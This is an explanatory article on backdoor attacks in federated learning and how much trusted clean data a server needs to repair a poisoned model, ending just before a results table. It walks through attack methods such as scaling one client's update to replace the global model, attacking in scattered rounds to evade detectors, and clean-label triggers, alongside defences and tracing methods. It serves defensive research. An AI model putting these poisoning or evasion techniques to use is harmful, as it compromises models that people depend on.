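# How Much Clean Data a Server Needs to Remove Backdoors in Federated Learning

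## Background: federated learning, backdoors and repair after training

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, which may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which combines the changes into a shared global model. Because the server never sees the data, it cannot check what any client trained on. A malicious client can therefore plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model give an output of the attacker's choosing whenever an input contains a particular pattern or feature, called the trigger. One remedy is to train the finished model a little further on a clean set, a small collection of examples that the server trusts. The number of examples needed depends on how resistant the backdoor is to further training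 and on what counts as removing it.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed and named federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phones in mind, because the photos people take and the words they type are good training data that few people want to upload.

Training runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current weights $w_t$, the numbers that fix the model's behaviour. Each chosen client trains that copy on its own examples, for one pass or several, and ends up with slightly different weights. It sends the server the difference, its update $\Delta_k$. The server then moves the global model by the weighted average of the updates:

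$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of examples that client $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total over the clients chosen in that round. The next round begins from $w_{t+1}$. This rule is called federated averaging, or FedAvg. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, describes it as the most widely used way of combining updates.

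McMahan and colleagues found that averaging the weights of two neural networks works well if both started from the same random weights, but badly if they started from different ones. On a handwritten-digit task, the average of two networks with the same starting weights performed better than either network. This is why every client in a round begins from the same $w_t$.

The weighting has a weak spot, since $n_k$ is whatever the client claims it is. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, gave every client the same weight in their experiments for exactly this reason: an attacker could otherwise claim a huge dataset and drown out the rest. With $N$ equal clients, all of them taking part, the rule becomes

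$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \Delta_k$$

The server never receives an example or a label, and it cannot confirm that a client followed the training procedure. In the plain form of the method, it receives each client's update separately. McMahan and colleagues noted in a footnote that, for a simple model based on word counts, the non-zero entries of an update can reveal exactly which words a user typed. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues later wrote that updates do not reflect personal information about users, which overstates how private updates are.

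Designers of federated systems therefore often add a cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation. *DisAgg* (2026) proposes one such protocol, with the usual guarantee that the server learns the sum of all the updates and nothing about any single one. *CQSA* (2026), which proposes another, notes that a server is less able to detect a misbehaving client when it cannot see individual updates.

### What a backdoor looks like

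Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard example of a backdoor in *BadNets*, using 8,612 images of American traffic signs and a detector that classifies signs as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. They copied images of stop signs, put a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on each copy, labelled the copies as speed-limit signs, and added them to the training data. The trained detector classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. When Gu and colleagues stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

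Two numbers describe a model in this condition. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs that get the attacker's output}}{\text{all triggered inputs}}$$

With a yellow square as the trigger, the attack success rate is 90.3%. Benign accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The backdoored detector averaged 89.3% on clean images, against 90.0% for a detector that Gu and colleagues trained without a backdoor. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and also needs high benign accuracy, because a model that performs poorly on ordinary inputs won't be used.

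A test on ordinary images does not expose the backdoor because none of them carries the sticker that triggers it. Accuracy on individual classes did change somewhat (it fell from 88.3% to 82.9% on speed-limit signs and rose from 91.0% to 93.3% on warning signs), but a server in a federated system has no backdoor-free version of its model to compare with, and it could not infer anything about stickers from differences of this size.

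A trigger can be a feature already in the scene, rather than an added sticker, so nobody has to alter the image when the attack takes place. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) call this a semantic backdoor. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, they trained image classifiers to label cars with racing stripes as birds while still labelling other cars as cars.

### How one client's update survives the average

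Gu and colleagues poisoned the training data of a single model. In federated learning the attacker holds only one client's share, and averaging dilutes it. Suppose there are 20 equal clients and one of them is malicious. Consider one weight of the model, now at 0.50, which the attacker wants to move to 0.90. The attacker's client sends a change of 0.40. The 19 honest clients send small changes in both directions that add up to, say, 0.02. The new value is

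$$0.50 + \frac{0.40 + 0.02}{20} = 0.521$$

and almost nothing of the attack is left. But the server accepts whatever number a client sends. If the attacker multiplies the change by 20 and sends 8.00, the same average gives

$$0.50 + \frac{8.00 + 0.02}{20} = 0.901$$

which is the attacker's target, near enough. Do this for every weight at once and the attacker's model replaces the global one.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call the method model replacement. It assumes that the honest updates roughly cancel out, which they tend to do once the global model has nearly finished learning. With a multiplier of 100, one malicious client acting in one round raised the global model's success on the backdoor task to almost 100% without harming its performance on the main task, and the backdoor faded only gradually in later rounds. Poisoning one client's data without scaling its update failed in the same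 single-round test. Wu and colleagues found that honest updates did not cancel as neatly in their experiments, and they tuned the multiplier between 1 and the number of clients.

A malicious client can also plant a backdoor without scaling, by taking part in many rounds and changing the model a little each time. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found this slow when the client only trained on poisoned data. Small changes are harder to detect, though, because a server that can inspect clients' changes would easily spot one of 8.00 among others of a few hundredths.

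### Stopping the update or repairing the model

Some defences, called robust aggregation here, discard or limit unusual updates while the server is combining them. Norm bounding shrinks any update whose overall size exceeds a cap, and Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. But honest updates also vary, because one person's photos are not a fair sample of everybody's (such data is called non-IID). Wu and colleagues argue that this variation is enough to hide an attacker's update. Most of these rules also require the server to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents.

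The alternative is to repair the model after training, removing the backdoor while preserving benign accuracy. Repair works on the global model alone, so the server does not have to see any client's update. One method, pruning, removes neurons that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, in the hope that these serve the backdoor. Another, fine-tuning, trains the model further on examples that the server holds.

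Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hammer and Anvil* that a server could remove a backdoor by replacing all the weights with random numbers, but this would also erase everything else the model had learned. The difficulty is keeping the rest, which the server's examples define. These examples therefore have to be clean, meaning free of triggers and correctly labelled. If the set includes a few stop signs with yellow squares and the label "speed limit", fine-tuning teaches the model the backdoor again. Pruning fails in a similar way, because the neurons that respond to the yellow squares no longer look inactive. A server that measures its progress on contaminated examples will also count a surviving backdoor as correct behaviour.

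The clients are an unsuitable source of examples because they joined on the understanding that their data would stay with them. Wu and colleagues add that no one can guarantee clean inputs from a group that includes hidden attackers.

Even perfectly clean examples act on a backdoor only indirectly. A clean set contains no stop sign with a sticker and the right label, so nothing in it contradicts the hidden rule. Further training may happen to change the weights enough to overwrite the rule, but it doesn't always. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored detector for American signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish ones. The new detector was right on 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. For a detector retrained from a clean American one, the gap was much smaller, 72.7% against 70.2%. They left the earlier layers unchanged, as was common when adapting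 a model to a new task, so this was not a serious attempt at repair, but it does show that a backdoor can survive a good deal of training on clean data.

### The common test and its 50% line

Most of the direct evidence on clean sets in federated learning comes from experiments by Fenaux and colleagues. Their main setting, used in most of the experiments, is CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. All 20 clients take part in every round, and 1, 2, 4 or 8 of them are malicious. They leave out 9, which would still be a minority, because Krum's mathematical guarantee covers at most 8. The trigger is usually a pixel pattern in the style of Gu and colleagues, and sometimes a pattern blended into the picture. Their strongest attackers know the defence in advance and see every honest update before sending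 their own, which is far more than a real attacker could count on. They also tested their best defences on non-IID client data and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

The clean set comes out of the same 50,000 images, and the clients divide what remains at random into equal shares:

| Clean set | Share of training images | Images per client |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2,500 |
| 500 images | 1% | 2,475 |
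| 2,000 images | 4% | 2,400 |

This setup makes the server's task easier in two ways, because its clean images come from exactly the same source as the clients' images and every client's data resembles every other's. The proportions also differ from those of a network of phones, where McMahan and colleagues expected far more clients than examples per client. Here, 20 clients hold about 2,500 images each. One malicious client therefore has a twentieth of the weight in every round, much more than one phone among thousands would have. Percentages from this setup will not carry over unchanged to a system with a different number of clients or a different division of data among them.

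Fenaux and colleagues count an attack as successful when the ASR is above 50%, and a defence as successful when repair brings the ASR below 50%. They took this threshold from earlier work, including the papers that introduced the Neurotoxin and Forget-Me-Not attacks. It is a reasonably demanding test for a new attack but a much easier one for a defence, which can pass with an ASR just under 50%.

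In one test, eight malicious clients used Forget-Me-Not, and the server repaired the model with 2,000 clean images. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 95.5% to 35.70%. In another test with the same number of malicious clients and images, a model that the server had trained with Krum had an ASR of 36.28% after repair. Both count as defended. Yet in runs where the attack had never taken hold, ordinary mistakes produced an ASR of only about 4% to 6%. A repaired model at 35% still gives the attacker's output six to nine times as often.

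At an ASR of 35%, roughly one stickered stop sign in three would still be read as a speed limit. An attacker with three stickered signs would have a 73% chance that at least one works, if each works or fails independently ($1 - 0.65^3$). Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out more generally that a security hole is dangerous even when attackers can't exploit it every time. The drop from 95.5% to 35.70% is still a real improvement, and many of the repaired models in these experiments end up far lower. But both kinds of result are called "defended", so the ASR is more informative than that label.

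In practice, the defender needs to know how the ASR after repair depends on the size of the clean set. More clean examples should make repair safer because they show the wanted behaviour more fully, so the server can change the model's weights further without badly reducing its ordinary accuracy. Fenaux and colleagues argue that fine-tuning always removes the backdoor if the set is large enough, since the server could then retrain the model on it. But a server with that much clean data would have had no reason to involve the clients, and so would face no malicious client. Even when the set is much smaller, each added example has to come from somewhere other than the clients, and someone has to confirm that it is clean.

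## How large the clean set can be before federated learning loses its purpose

A server can retrain a backdoored model from scratch in two ways. It can train a new model without clients, which takes a lot of its own clean data. Or it can rerun the federated training with the same clients except the attackers, which takes no clean data but requires knowing who the attackers were. Only the first option sets an upper limit on the size of the clean set, because a server that can train a good model alone doesn't need clients.

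### The server-only baseline

When Fenaux and colleagues argue that enough clean data always removes a backdoor, they have in mind a server training alone. Their argument holds for training from scratch, because fresh random weights contain nothing from the attacker. Fine-tuning starts from the backdoored weights, and if it is gentle, it could leave the backdoor in place even with a very large clean set, since the backdoor causes no errors on clean images. So "always" holds only for a server that is willing to discard the old weights, along with everything the honest clients contributed.

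How much would the server be giving up? It can find out by training a model from scratch on the clean set alone, which gives the server-only baseline, and comparing that with the repaired federated model. For a clean set of $c$ examples, the benefit left to federation is

$$G(c) = A_{\text{repaired}}(c) - A_{\text{server}}(c)$$

where both terms are benign accuracy on the same test images. If $G(c)$ is close to zero, nothing useful that the clients taught the model has survived the repair, or else the server already had it. As the clean set grows, the server-only model should catch up, because it has further to climb.

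Fenaux and colleagues set aside 2,400 of MNIST's 60,000 training images (4%) as the clean set, which left 2,880 for each of the 20 clients. A model trained on the clean set alone reached 94.67% accuracy. The lowest accuracy among their repaired models, which had faced between one and eight malicious clients, was 97.39%, so $G$ was at least 2.72 points. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, that is 261 mistakes instead of 533, so training with the clients roughly halved the error even after an attack and a repair.

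But some clients may be malicious, and accuracy on ordinary digits doesn't measure the backdoor they leave behind. With eight malicious clients, the repaired model scored 97.90% on ordinary digits and still gave the attacker's output on 23.91% of triggered ones. The server-only model has no backdoor, so the trigger should have no special effect on it. Most people would take the extra 3.23 points of accuracy for sorting old letters by postcode, but the less accurate model may well be better for reading the amounts on cheques, where somebody profits from a misreading. The choice is easier with one malicious client, where the remaining ASR was 8.63%. A server should therefore consider both $G$ and the remaining ASR, as far as it can estimate the ASR.

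MNIST is also an easy task, and a model that reaches 94.67% accuracy from 2,400 images leaves the clients little to add. On a harder task the baseline would be lower and $G$ could be much larger, provided that the repair preserves what the model learned from the clients. In one CIFAR-10 test with 500 clean images, fine-tuning cut a model's accuracy from 84.53% to 32.97%, even though the model had never learned the backdoor. Guessing would give 10%, and a network trained on those 500 images alone might do about as well as the repaired model. Federation can therefore lose its purpose even with a very small clean set, because the repair can destroy most of what the clients contributed.

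The baseline, a model trained only on the server's clean set, takes little compute, and the server can train it before recruiting any clients. If it is already good enough for the job, the server can stop there. The baseline needs well-tuned settings and the usual techniques for small datasets, such as training on flipped and cropped copies of each image, because a poorly trained one makes federated learning look more useful than it is.

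Measuring $G$ precisely is harder, because the server must compare the two models on clean images that neither has trained on. Suppose a server with 2,400 clean digits holds back 400 for testing. At the error rates above, it would expect about 21 mistakes from the server-only model and 10 from the repaired one. It could probably tell that the repaired model was better, but not by how much. If the true difference were half a percentage point, the expected gap would be only two images.

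If the server's images all come from one source, the measured $G$ may understate what the clients added. The clients may have taught the model about kinds of input that the clean set lacks, and a test set from the same source will lack them too.

### Percentages, client shares and counts

Fenaux and colleagues keep the clean set small with two rules of thumb. The clean set should be a small fraction of all the training data, for example 1% to 4%, because a server with much more could train a central model by itself. It should also be smaller than the average client's dataset, so that the server is in effect one more client, but a trusted one. With 20 equal clients the rules are easy to reconcile. Each client's share is 5%, so a clean set of 4% satisfies both. (One of their experiments varies the size of the clean set up to 5,000 images. That is 10% of the data and more than twice what a client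 holds, so the largest size breaks both rules.)

The two rules produce very different results when there are more clients. The table below divides CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images equally among the clients and compares each client's share with the two main clean sets. The figures are calculated and don't come from an experiment.

| Clients | Images per client | 500 clean images (1%) | 2,000 clean images (4%) |
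|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,500 | 0.2 shares | 0.8 shares |
| 100 | 500 | 1 share | 4 shares |
| 1,000 | 50 | 10 shares | 40 shares |

If the clean images come out of the same pool, the limit is slightly tighter. With $N$ images in total and $K$ clients, each client holds $(N-c)/K$, and the clean set is smaller than that only if

$$c < \frac{N}{K+1}$$

For 50,000 images, this allows 2,380 clean images with 20 clients, 495 with 100 and 49 with 1,000. Even the 1% set, at 500 images, is slightly too large with 100 clients, which is not an unusual number. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) used 100 clients for every dataset it tested, including CIFAR-10.

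The size of a client's share can be arbitrary. One of their datasets contains 72,491 training tweets by 927 people, whom Jia and colleagues sorted at random into 100 groups, treating each group as a client. Each client then holds about 725 tweets on average. If each person were a client, the average would be 78, and the client-share rule would permit a clean set almost nine tenths smaller, even though a model trained on 725 clean tweets would perform the same in either case.

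Limiting the server's clean set to one client's share of the data is cautious but has some basis. Clients presumably join because their own data are not enough, and a server with no more data than a client is probably in the same position. The limit is far too cautious for phones, though. With 1,000 clients, it allows about 49 images, or five per class, and a company that can run a network of 1,000 phones can surely take more photographs than that.

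A percentage has the opposite problem, since it can make the clean set too large when the clients hold a lot of data. If they held ten million images between them, 4% would be 400,000, which is eight times the whole CIFAR-10 training set. For many tasks, a server with that many clean images could train a good model alone. In a small federation, a percentage can give the server too few images. Jia and colleagues also used 13,000 photographs of fruit in ten classes, and 1% of those is 13 per class. The server also has to rely on the clients' reports to know the total. An attacker who can claim a huge dataset to gain weight in the average can also inflate this total.

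An absolute count, preferably with the number per class, is a better limit than a percentage of the total data, because what a server can learn from 2,000 images depends on the images and the task, not on how many images other people have. No single count will suit every task, but a server can look for its own limit by training baselines on, say, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 of its clean examples and measuring how fast accuracy rises. The clean set is too large for federation to make sense once the baseline is good enough for the intended use or $G$ is too small to justify involving clients, which might happen at 0.1% of the total data or at 30%.

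### Running the federation again without the attackers

Even when a server can't train a good model alone, rerunning federated training from scratch may still be better than repairing the backdoored model. A rerun still uses the honest clients' data, and it discards every weight that the attackers influenced. However, the server must identify the attackers, bring the other clients back and repeat the training.

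Identifying the malicious clients is the hardest part. If the server could recognise them during training, it would have excluded them then, but often it can't. Jia and colleagues give the example of the defence FLDetector, which looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent from one round to the next. A client that poisons its own data but otherwise follows the procedure produces consistent updates.

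Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, in *Never Too Late* (2022), hid their attack differently, by having a few clients alternate between behaving well and badly. On MNIST, three attackers among 100 clients attacked in five rounds, with three quiet rounds between attacks. The attack success rate reached about 94% while benign accuracy stayed stable. A detector that monitors clients' reported errors raised no warning in any of the five rounds.

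Zeng and colleagues concluded that the server should trace the attackers once somebody has caught an input with the trigger. Their method needs only one such input. The server runs it through the global model saved after each round and compares each output with the finished model's. A sudden jump towards the finished model's wrong answer suggests that someone strengthened the backdoor in that round. Three anomaly detectors vote on which jumps are suspicious. The server then flags the clients who took part in more than two of the suspicious rounds.

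The summary of results gives an accuracy of about 80% for detecting attack rounds and about 50% for identifying attackers. The 80% is precision, the share of flagged rounds that were attack rounds. Recall, the share of attack rounds that the method found, was only 35% to 70%, depending on the test. For attackers, recall ranged from 41% to 83% and precision from 46% to 79%.

Attackers are hard to identify partly because they are rare. Zeng and colleagues reason that an attacker is at least five times as likely as an honest client to appear in an attack round, so two appearances make guilt 25 times as likely as innocence. This leaves out the starting odds. With three attackers among 100 clients, the odds before any evidence are 3 to 97. Multiplying by 25 gives 75 to 97, a 44% chance that the suspect is guilty. A third appearance would raise it to 79% if the server had identified the attack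 rounds correctly, but it has misidentified some of them.

These error rates are a serious problem for a rerun. The lowest figures come from a test on pictures of clothing with ten attackers, each of whom planted part of the trigger. The method found about four of the ten and also flagged nearly five honest clients. A server that removed everyone flagged would rerun training with about six attackers still present, twice as many as the MNIST attack needed. Zeng and colleagues reject the rerun because it uses a lot of resources and doesn't guarantee a clean model. They instead subtract the suspects' stored updates from the finished model.

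Jia and colleagues took up the problem two years later with a method called FLForensics. It also starts from one caught input $x$, which the model wrongly gives the attacker's label $y$. For each client $i$ the server adds up how far that client's updates pushed the model towards this mistake:

$$s_i = -\sum_{t} \alpha_t \,\nabla \ell(x, y; w_t)^{\top} \Delta_i^{(t)}$$

The loss $\ell$ is low when the model confidently answers $y$, and the gradient $\nabla \ell$ points in the direction that raises the loss. $\Delta_i^{(t)}$ is the client's update in round $t$, and $\alpha_t$ is the step size. The sum covers every round that the client took part in and the server stored. A large positive score means the client's updates made the wrong answer more likely.

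An honest client can also have a large score. If the attacker's label is "speed limit" and an honest client has mostly photographs of speed-limit signs, its updates will push many kinds of images towards that label. So the server computes a second score with the same label $y$ and a different input that has no trigger, which can even be random noise. The honest client should score high on both inputs, and the attacker only on the caught input. The server groups clients with similar pairs of scores. Among the groups that pushed towards the mistake, it flags those whose second score is low relative to the first.

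Jia and colleagues report accurate tracing on five datasets, including against attackers who adapt to the method. By default, 20 of their 100 clients are malicious and attack in every round, which leaves far more evidence than five scattered attacks would, although the researchers also vary the number of attackers and the share of rounds attacked. The flagging rule compares each suspicious group with the average over all suspicious groups, and at least one group is always at or below that average. So if the server mistakes an ordinary error for an attack, it is likely to expel honest clients. The server must first confirm that the caught input is part of an attack, and Jia and colleagues adapt their method to check this as well.

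FLForensics needs stored updates from individual clients, so it doesn't work under ordinary secure aggregation. The tracing method of Zeng and colleagues needs only the saved global models and a record of who took part in each round. A server could still keep those, but it couldn't use them to subtract a suspect's updates. Identifying the malicious clients may not be enough for a rerun either, because an attacker who created fake clients, rather than taking over real ones, could register new ones after the server expels them.

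Retraining without the attackers also takes more computation and communication than fine-tuning. In the MNIST experiment of Fenaux and colleagues, training took 100 rounds. Suppose the server has somehow identified all eight attackers and reruns the training with the remaining 12 clients. It must collect 1,200 updates, and if each client goes through its 2,880 images once per round, the clients process about 3.5 million images in total. Fine-tuning for 100 passes over 2,400 clean images processes 240,000 images, about a fourteenth as many, all on the server. The rerun also loses any good data the eight expelled clients had.

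When the clients are a few hospitals under contract, rerunning the training may still be the best option, because the server's operator knows who they are, can question a suspect and can ask the others to start again. A rerun is harder in a network of phones, because many of the original participants will have gone offline, changed their data or lost interest by the time someone detects a triggered input.

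## Where the server's clean data can come from, and what can be done without it

A server that can't rerun the training has to repair its existing model using examples that don't come from the clients. Some researchers doubt that it will have such examples. Wu and colleagues argued in 2020 that pruning needs clean data representative of all the clients, which a server in federated learning typically can't get. Wu, Yang and colleagues repeated the argument in a later conference version, *Toward Cleansing Backdoored Neural Networks in Federated Learning*. In *SCRUB-FL*, Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) also object on privacy grounds that having labelled clean data on the server goes against the principles of federated learning.

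Fenaux and colleagues briefly suggest that the server's operator could act as a trusted client and use its own data, or use public data or data from a small group of users who opt in. They don't test any of these sources, and take their clean set from the same benchmark images as the clients' data.

The privacy objection is only partly right. Federated learning protects the data on clients' devices, and an operator can photograph road signs itself without taking any of that data. The practical objection is more serious, because people often choose federated learning for data that are hard to get any other way, such as medical scans and private messages. But the researchers who raise it also keep some clean data on the server, so the disagreement is about how much a server can get. Wu and colleagues use a small validation set to decide when to stop pruning. Wehbi and colleagues use 500 correctly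 labelled images, as many as in the smaller of the two main clean sets in *Hammer and Anvil*.

In *FLTrust* (2020), the server collects a small "root dataset" of clean data before training starts and uses it to score the clients' updates. In tests on six datasets, with a large fraction of malicious clients, the global model was as accurate as one trained by ordinary federated averaging without an attack. But an accurate model can still contain a backdoor. When Wehbi and colleagues tested this defence against backdoors, with 20% to 40% of the clients malicious, the average ASR was 68.43% on CIFAR-10 and 54.78% on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The server could also use the root dataset to repair the finished model.

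### Five possible sources

The table compares the three sources that Fenaux and colleagues name with two others, paid collection and generated data. The entries are general expectations and don't come from an experiment.

| Source | Cost | Privacy | Who checks the labels | Match with client data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's own data | Low if the data exist already | Depends on what its customers or patients agreed to | Operator's staff | Good only if clients resemble the operator |
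| Public data | Low, apart from checking | Usually minor, but web photos show real people | The publisher, then the operator | Often poor |
| Opt-in users | Recruitment and storage | Volunteers give up the protection that other clients keep | The users, or staff who then see the data | Close, but volunteers may be unusual |
| Paid collection | Highest per example | Manageable by contract | Paid annotators | Depends on the instructions |
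| Generated data | Low per example | Minor, unless the generator learned from clients | Staff, by checking samples | Uncertain |

The operator knows where its own data came from, which makes them the safest choice in that respect. But data from a "trusted client" are only as useful as a typical client's data. In most of their experiments, Wu and colleagues gave each client images from just three of the ten classes. If the server had one such client's data, its clean set would lack seven classes, and fine-tuning on it could easily make the model forget them.

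Public data often have the wrong labels for the task, or labels for slightly different things, and someone may have tampered with the data. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, cite earlier work showing that an attacker could poison more than 0.15% of some datasets collected from the web. At 0.15%, a clean set of 2,000 images would contain three poisoned ones. These would help preserve the backdoor only if they carried the same trigger, so the attacker would have to tamper with both the federation and the public dataset. This is plausible if the attacker knows which public dataset the server will use.

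Relying on volunteers for clean data is risky because attackers can volunteer too. Suppose an attacker controls 50 of 1,000 phones and offers data from all of them, while 1% of the honest users opt in. The attacker would then control 50 of about 60 volunteers. Inviting phones at random doesn't help if honest users keep declining. Paying users might help, because the attacker's share would fall below 10% if half of the honest users accepted. Limiting how much each person can contribute would also prevent one volunteer from supplying half of the set.

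An operator that pays its own photographers or writers has more control, but it has to know what to ask for. Generated data are cheaper. The operator can ask an image generator for a thousand pictures of cats and label them all "cat", though someone still has to check that they show cats. The pictures may also be too clean or too typical. Wehbi and colleagues describe an earlier defence that used synthetic data to limit the activity of neurons, and they warn that poor data could make the defence cut away too much or leave the backdoor in place.

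### A few hospitals or a million phones

In a federation of ten hospitals, the operator may be a hospital itself, with thousands of scans and doctors who can label them. This is close to the trusted client that Fenaux and colleagues have in mind. But the scans come from the operator's own machines and patients. If it treats adults and several of the other hospitals treat children, repairing the model with its scans may harm the model's performance on children, and the operator wouldn't see the harm when testing on its own scans.

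It could ask each of the ten hospitals for 200 scans instead, if the law and the contracts allow it, which would give a more varied set of 2,000. But if one hospital is malicious, or someone has broken into its systems, up to a tenth of that set could be poisoned. Doctors' time is also expensive, and for rare diseases 2,000 scans may include only a handful of cases.

A company with a million phones has almost the opposite problem. It can pay people to collect ordinary photographs, and its employees have phones of their own, but it doesn't know what the private data on its customers' phones look like. For a keyboard that suggests the next word, nobody has to label the text, because the label is the word that comes next. Finding clean text that resembles users' messages is harder, because people write to their friends in slang, with misspellings, and sometimes in two languages at once, unlike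 most public text.

Fenaux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Wehbi and colleagues all simulated federations with public benchmarks. Their results show what a server could do with a given clean set, but not what clean data the operator of a real keyboard or hospital network would have.

### Checking that the examples are clean

Someone has to check the examples, and how much work that takes depends heavily on how the server sets the size of the clean set. Schneider and colleagues trained an image classifier centrally on 7.8 million images in 6,000 classes. They point out that validating just 1% of the images would mean looking at more than 78,000, which is more than all of CIFAR-100, a standard 100-class dataset. At five seconds per image, that would take about 108 hours, while a clean set of 2,000 images would take less than three.

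Inspecting the images takes little work for a task with ten classes. It takes far more with 6,000 classes, because even 13 images per class add up to 78,000, and few people can tell 6,000 kinds of object apart. A second person should also check the images, because people disagree about what they see.

Knowing who took the photographs is safer than inspecting them, because even careful inspectors will miss some poisoned images. Many attacks put a trigger on an image and also change its label, so an inspector can spot the wrong label. In a clean-label attack, the label is correct. Suppose the attacker wants a faint reflection to make the model answer "speed limit". Training on a correctly labelled photograph of a real speed-limit sign with that reflection strengthens the link between the reflection and the answer, and nothing about the image looks wrong. Schneider and colleagues mention reflections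 and slight warping as triggers of this kind. Wu and colleagues used a single-pixel trigger in some of their experiments, which an inspector would be unlikely to notice.

When the operator can't trace the origin of its data, software can help pick out a clean part. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) proposes Meta-Sift, a method that relies on the fact that a model trained only on clean data makes large errors on poisoned examples, however the attacker made them. It goes through the data twice and takes minutes. Across the attacks and datasets in the paper, it could confidently pick out a clean subset of about 5% of the data. Existing defences worked as well with these samples as with randomly chosen clean ones, or better.

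At a 5% yield, the server needs a pool of 40,000 examples to obtain 2,000 clean ones. That pool is two-thirds the size of CIFAR-10, and a server with that much data might not need clients. The method is more useful when the server needs only a few hundred examples and can download a large public dataset. The server can't use the method to sift the clients' data because it never sees that data.

The same paper found that many popular defences, including some of the best, are sensitive to how accurately the defender has selected the clean data. Even a few bad examples can matter, so the server would do better to leave out examples from less reliable sources, even if that makes the set smaller.

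Defences that use clean data to judge clients are also less reliable when the dataset is small or biased. Wehbi and colleagues report that one method for checking client gradients against a reference dataset raised false alarms in up to 51.5% of cases when the dataset was small. A dataset with no photographs of children could presumably cause a false alarm about an honest children's hospital.

### Letting the clients do the repair

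Wu and colleagues propose that a server with too little clean data can ask its clients to use their own data to help with the repair. Each client runs the finished model on its own images and records how active each neuron is in the last of the convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns. It then ranks the neurons by activity and sends the server only the ranking. The server averages the rankings and removes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy on its validation set falls too far.

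An attacker can send a false ranking to protect the neurons that serve the backdoor. A second version therefore has each client vote on whether to keep or remove each neuron, which limits how much one client can distort the result. If the server has no suitable validation set, it can also ask the clients to report the accuracy, but attackers can lie about that too.

Pruning worked poorly by itself. With 18 different pairs of true and false labels on MNIST, it brought the ASR below 10% in five cases with rankings and in seven with votes. In the other cases the backdoor seems to have used neurons that the model also needed for ordinary digits. Wu and colleagues therefore added another step. In the layer that they had pruned, they set a weight $w$ to zero if it was unusually large or small:

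$$|w - \mu| > \Delta\,\sigma$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the layer's weights, and $\Delta$ is a limit that the server lowers until accuracy starts to fall. The idea is that a backdoor that uses few neurons needs extreme weights to outweigh all the neurons that contribute to the right answer.

Pruning the model and then removing its extreme weights lowered the average ASR from 99.7% to 1.9% in tests on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with ten clients, one of them malicious. Accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 82.5%. To recover accuracy, the server can send the pruned model back to the clients for about ten more rounds of training before it removes the extreme weights. With this fine-tuning, accuracy was 86.4%, 1.7 points below the original, and the ASR was 6.4%.

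The ASR is higher with fine-tuning because the attacker takes part in it. The effect was much larger on CIFAR-10, where four of the ten clients were malicious and each planted a piece of the trigger. Pruning and weight removal reduced the ASR from 87.6% to 13.0% and accuracy from 72.4% to 71.0%. Fine-tuning then recovered half a percentage point of accuracy but raised the ASR to about 33%. For four of the nine target labels, the ASR was above 45%, just below the usual 50% threshold. With that many attackers, the server should skip fine-tuning and accept the slightly lower accuracy.

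This approach takes no data from the clients, but it assumes that most of them are honest and still available after training. Hospitals under contract can probably stay available. If the clients are phones, the server could recruit new ones for the pruning step, and Wu and colleagues note that more clients could join this step than took part in training.

### Subtracting the attacker and distilling the rest

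A server that knows who the attacker was can try to remove that client's contribution directly. The tracing method in *Never Too Late* already ended with such a subtraction. Wu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, follow it with a way to restore accuracy that needs no labels. With $N$ clients in every round, the server computes

$$w' = w_T - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_i^{(t)}$$

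where $w_T$ is the finished model and $\Delta_i^{(t)}$ is the update that the attacker $i$ sent in round $t$. The server needs only a running total for each client, so storage is cheap. It does have to see each client's updates separately, which secure aggregation prevents.

Subtraction usually wrecks the model, because the honest clients computed their later updates on top of weights that already included the attacker's. The server then repairs the damage by knowledge distillation, which means training one model to imitate the outputs of another. It shows unlabelled images to the original backdoored model, the teacher, and to the damaged one, the student, and trains the student to minimise

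$$\ell = \tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(z_{\text{teacher}}/\tau)\,\|\,\sigma(z_{\text{student}}/\tau)\big)$$

The $z$ are the models' raw scores for each class, and $\sigma$ turns them into probabilities. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The temperature $\tau$ spreads the probabilities out, so the student also learns which wrong classes the teacher gives relatively high probabilities. A backdoored teacher behaves normally on images without the trigger, so the student should learn the ordinary task without the backdoor.

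The table gives accuracy, then ASR, from tests with ten clients, one of them malicious from the first round. The unlabelled set was as large as one client's dataset and came from the same source. VGG16, MobileNet and AlexNet are image classifiers. DistilBERT is a small language model, used here to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The backdoor's trigger in those reviews is a harmless-looking sentence.

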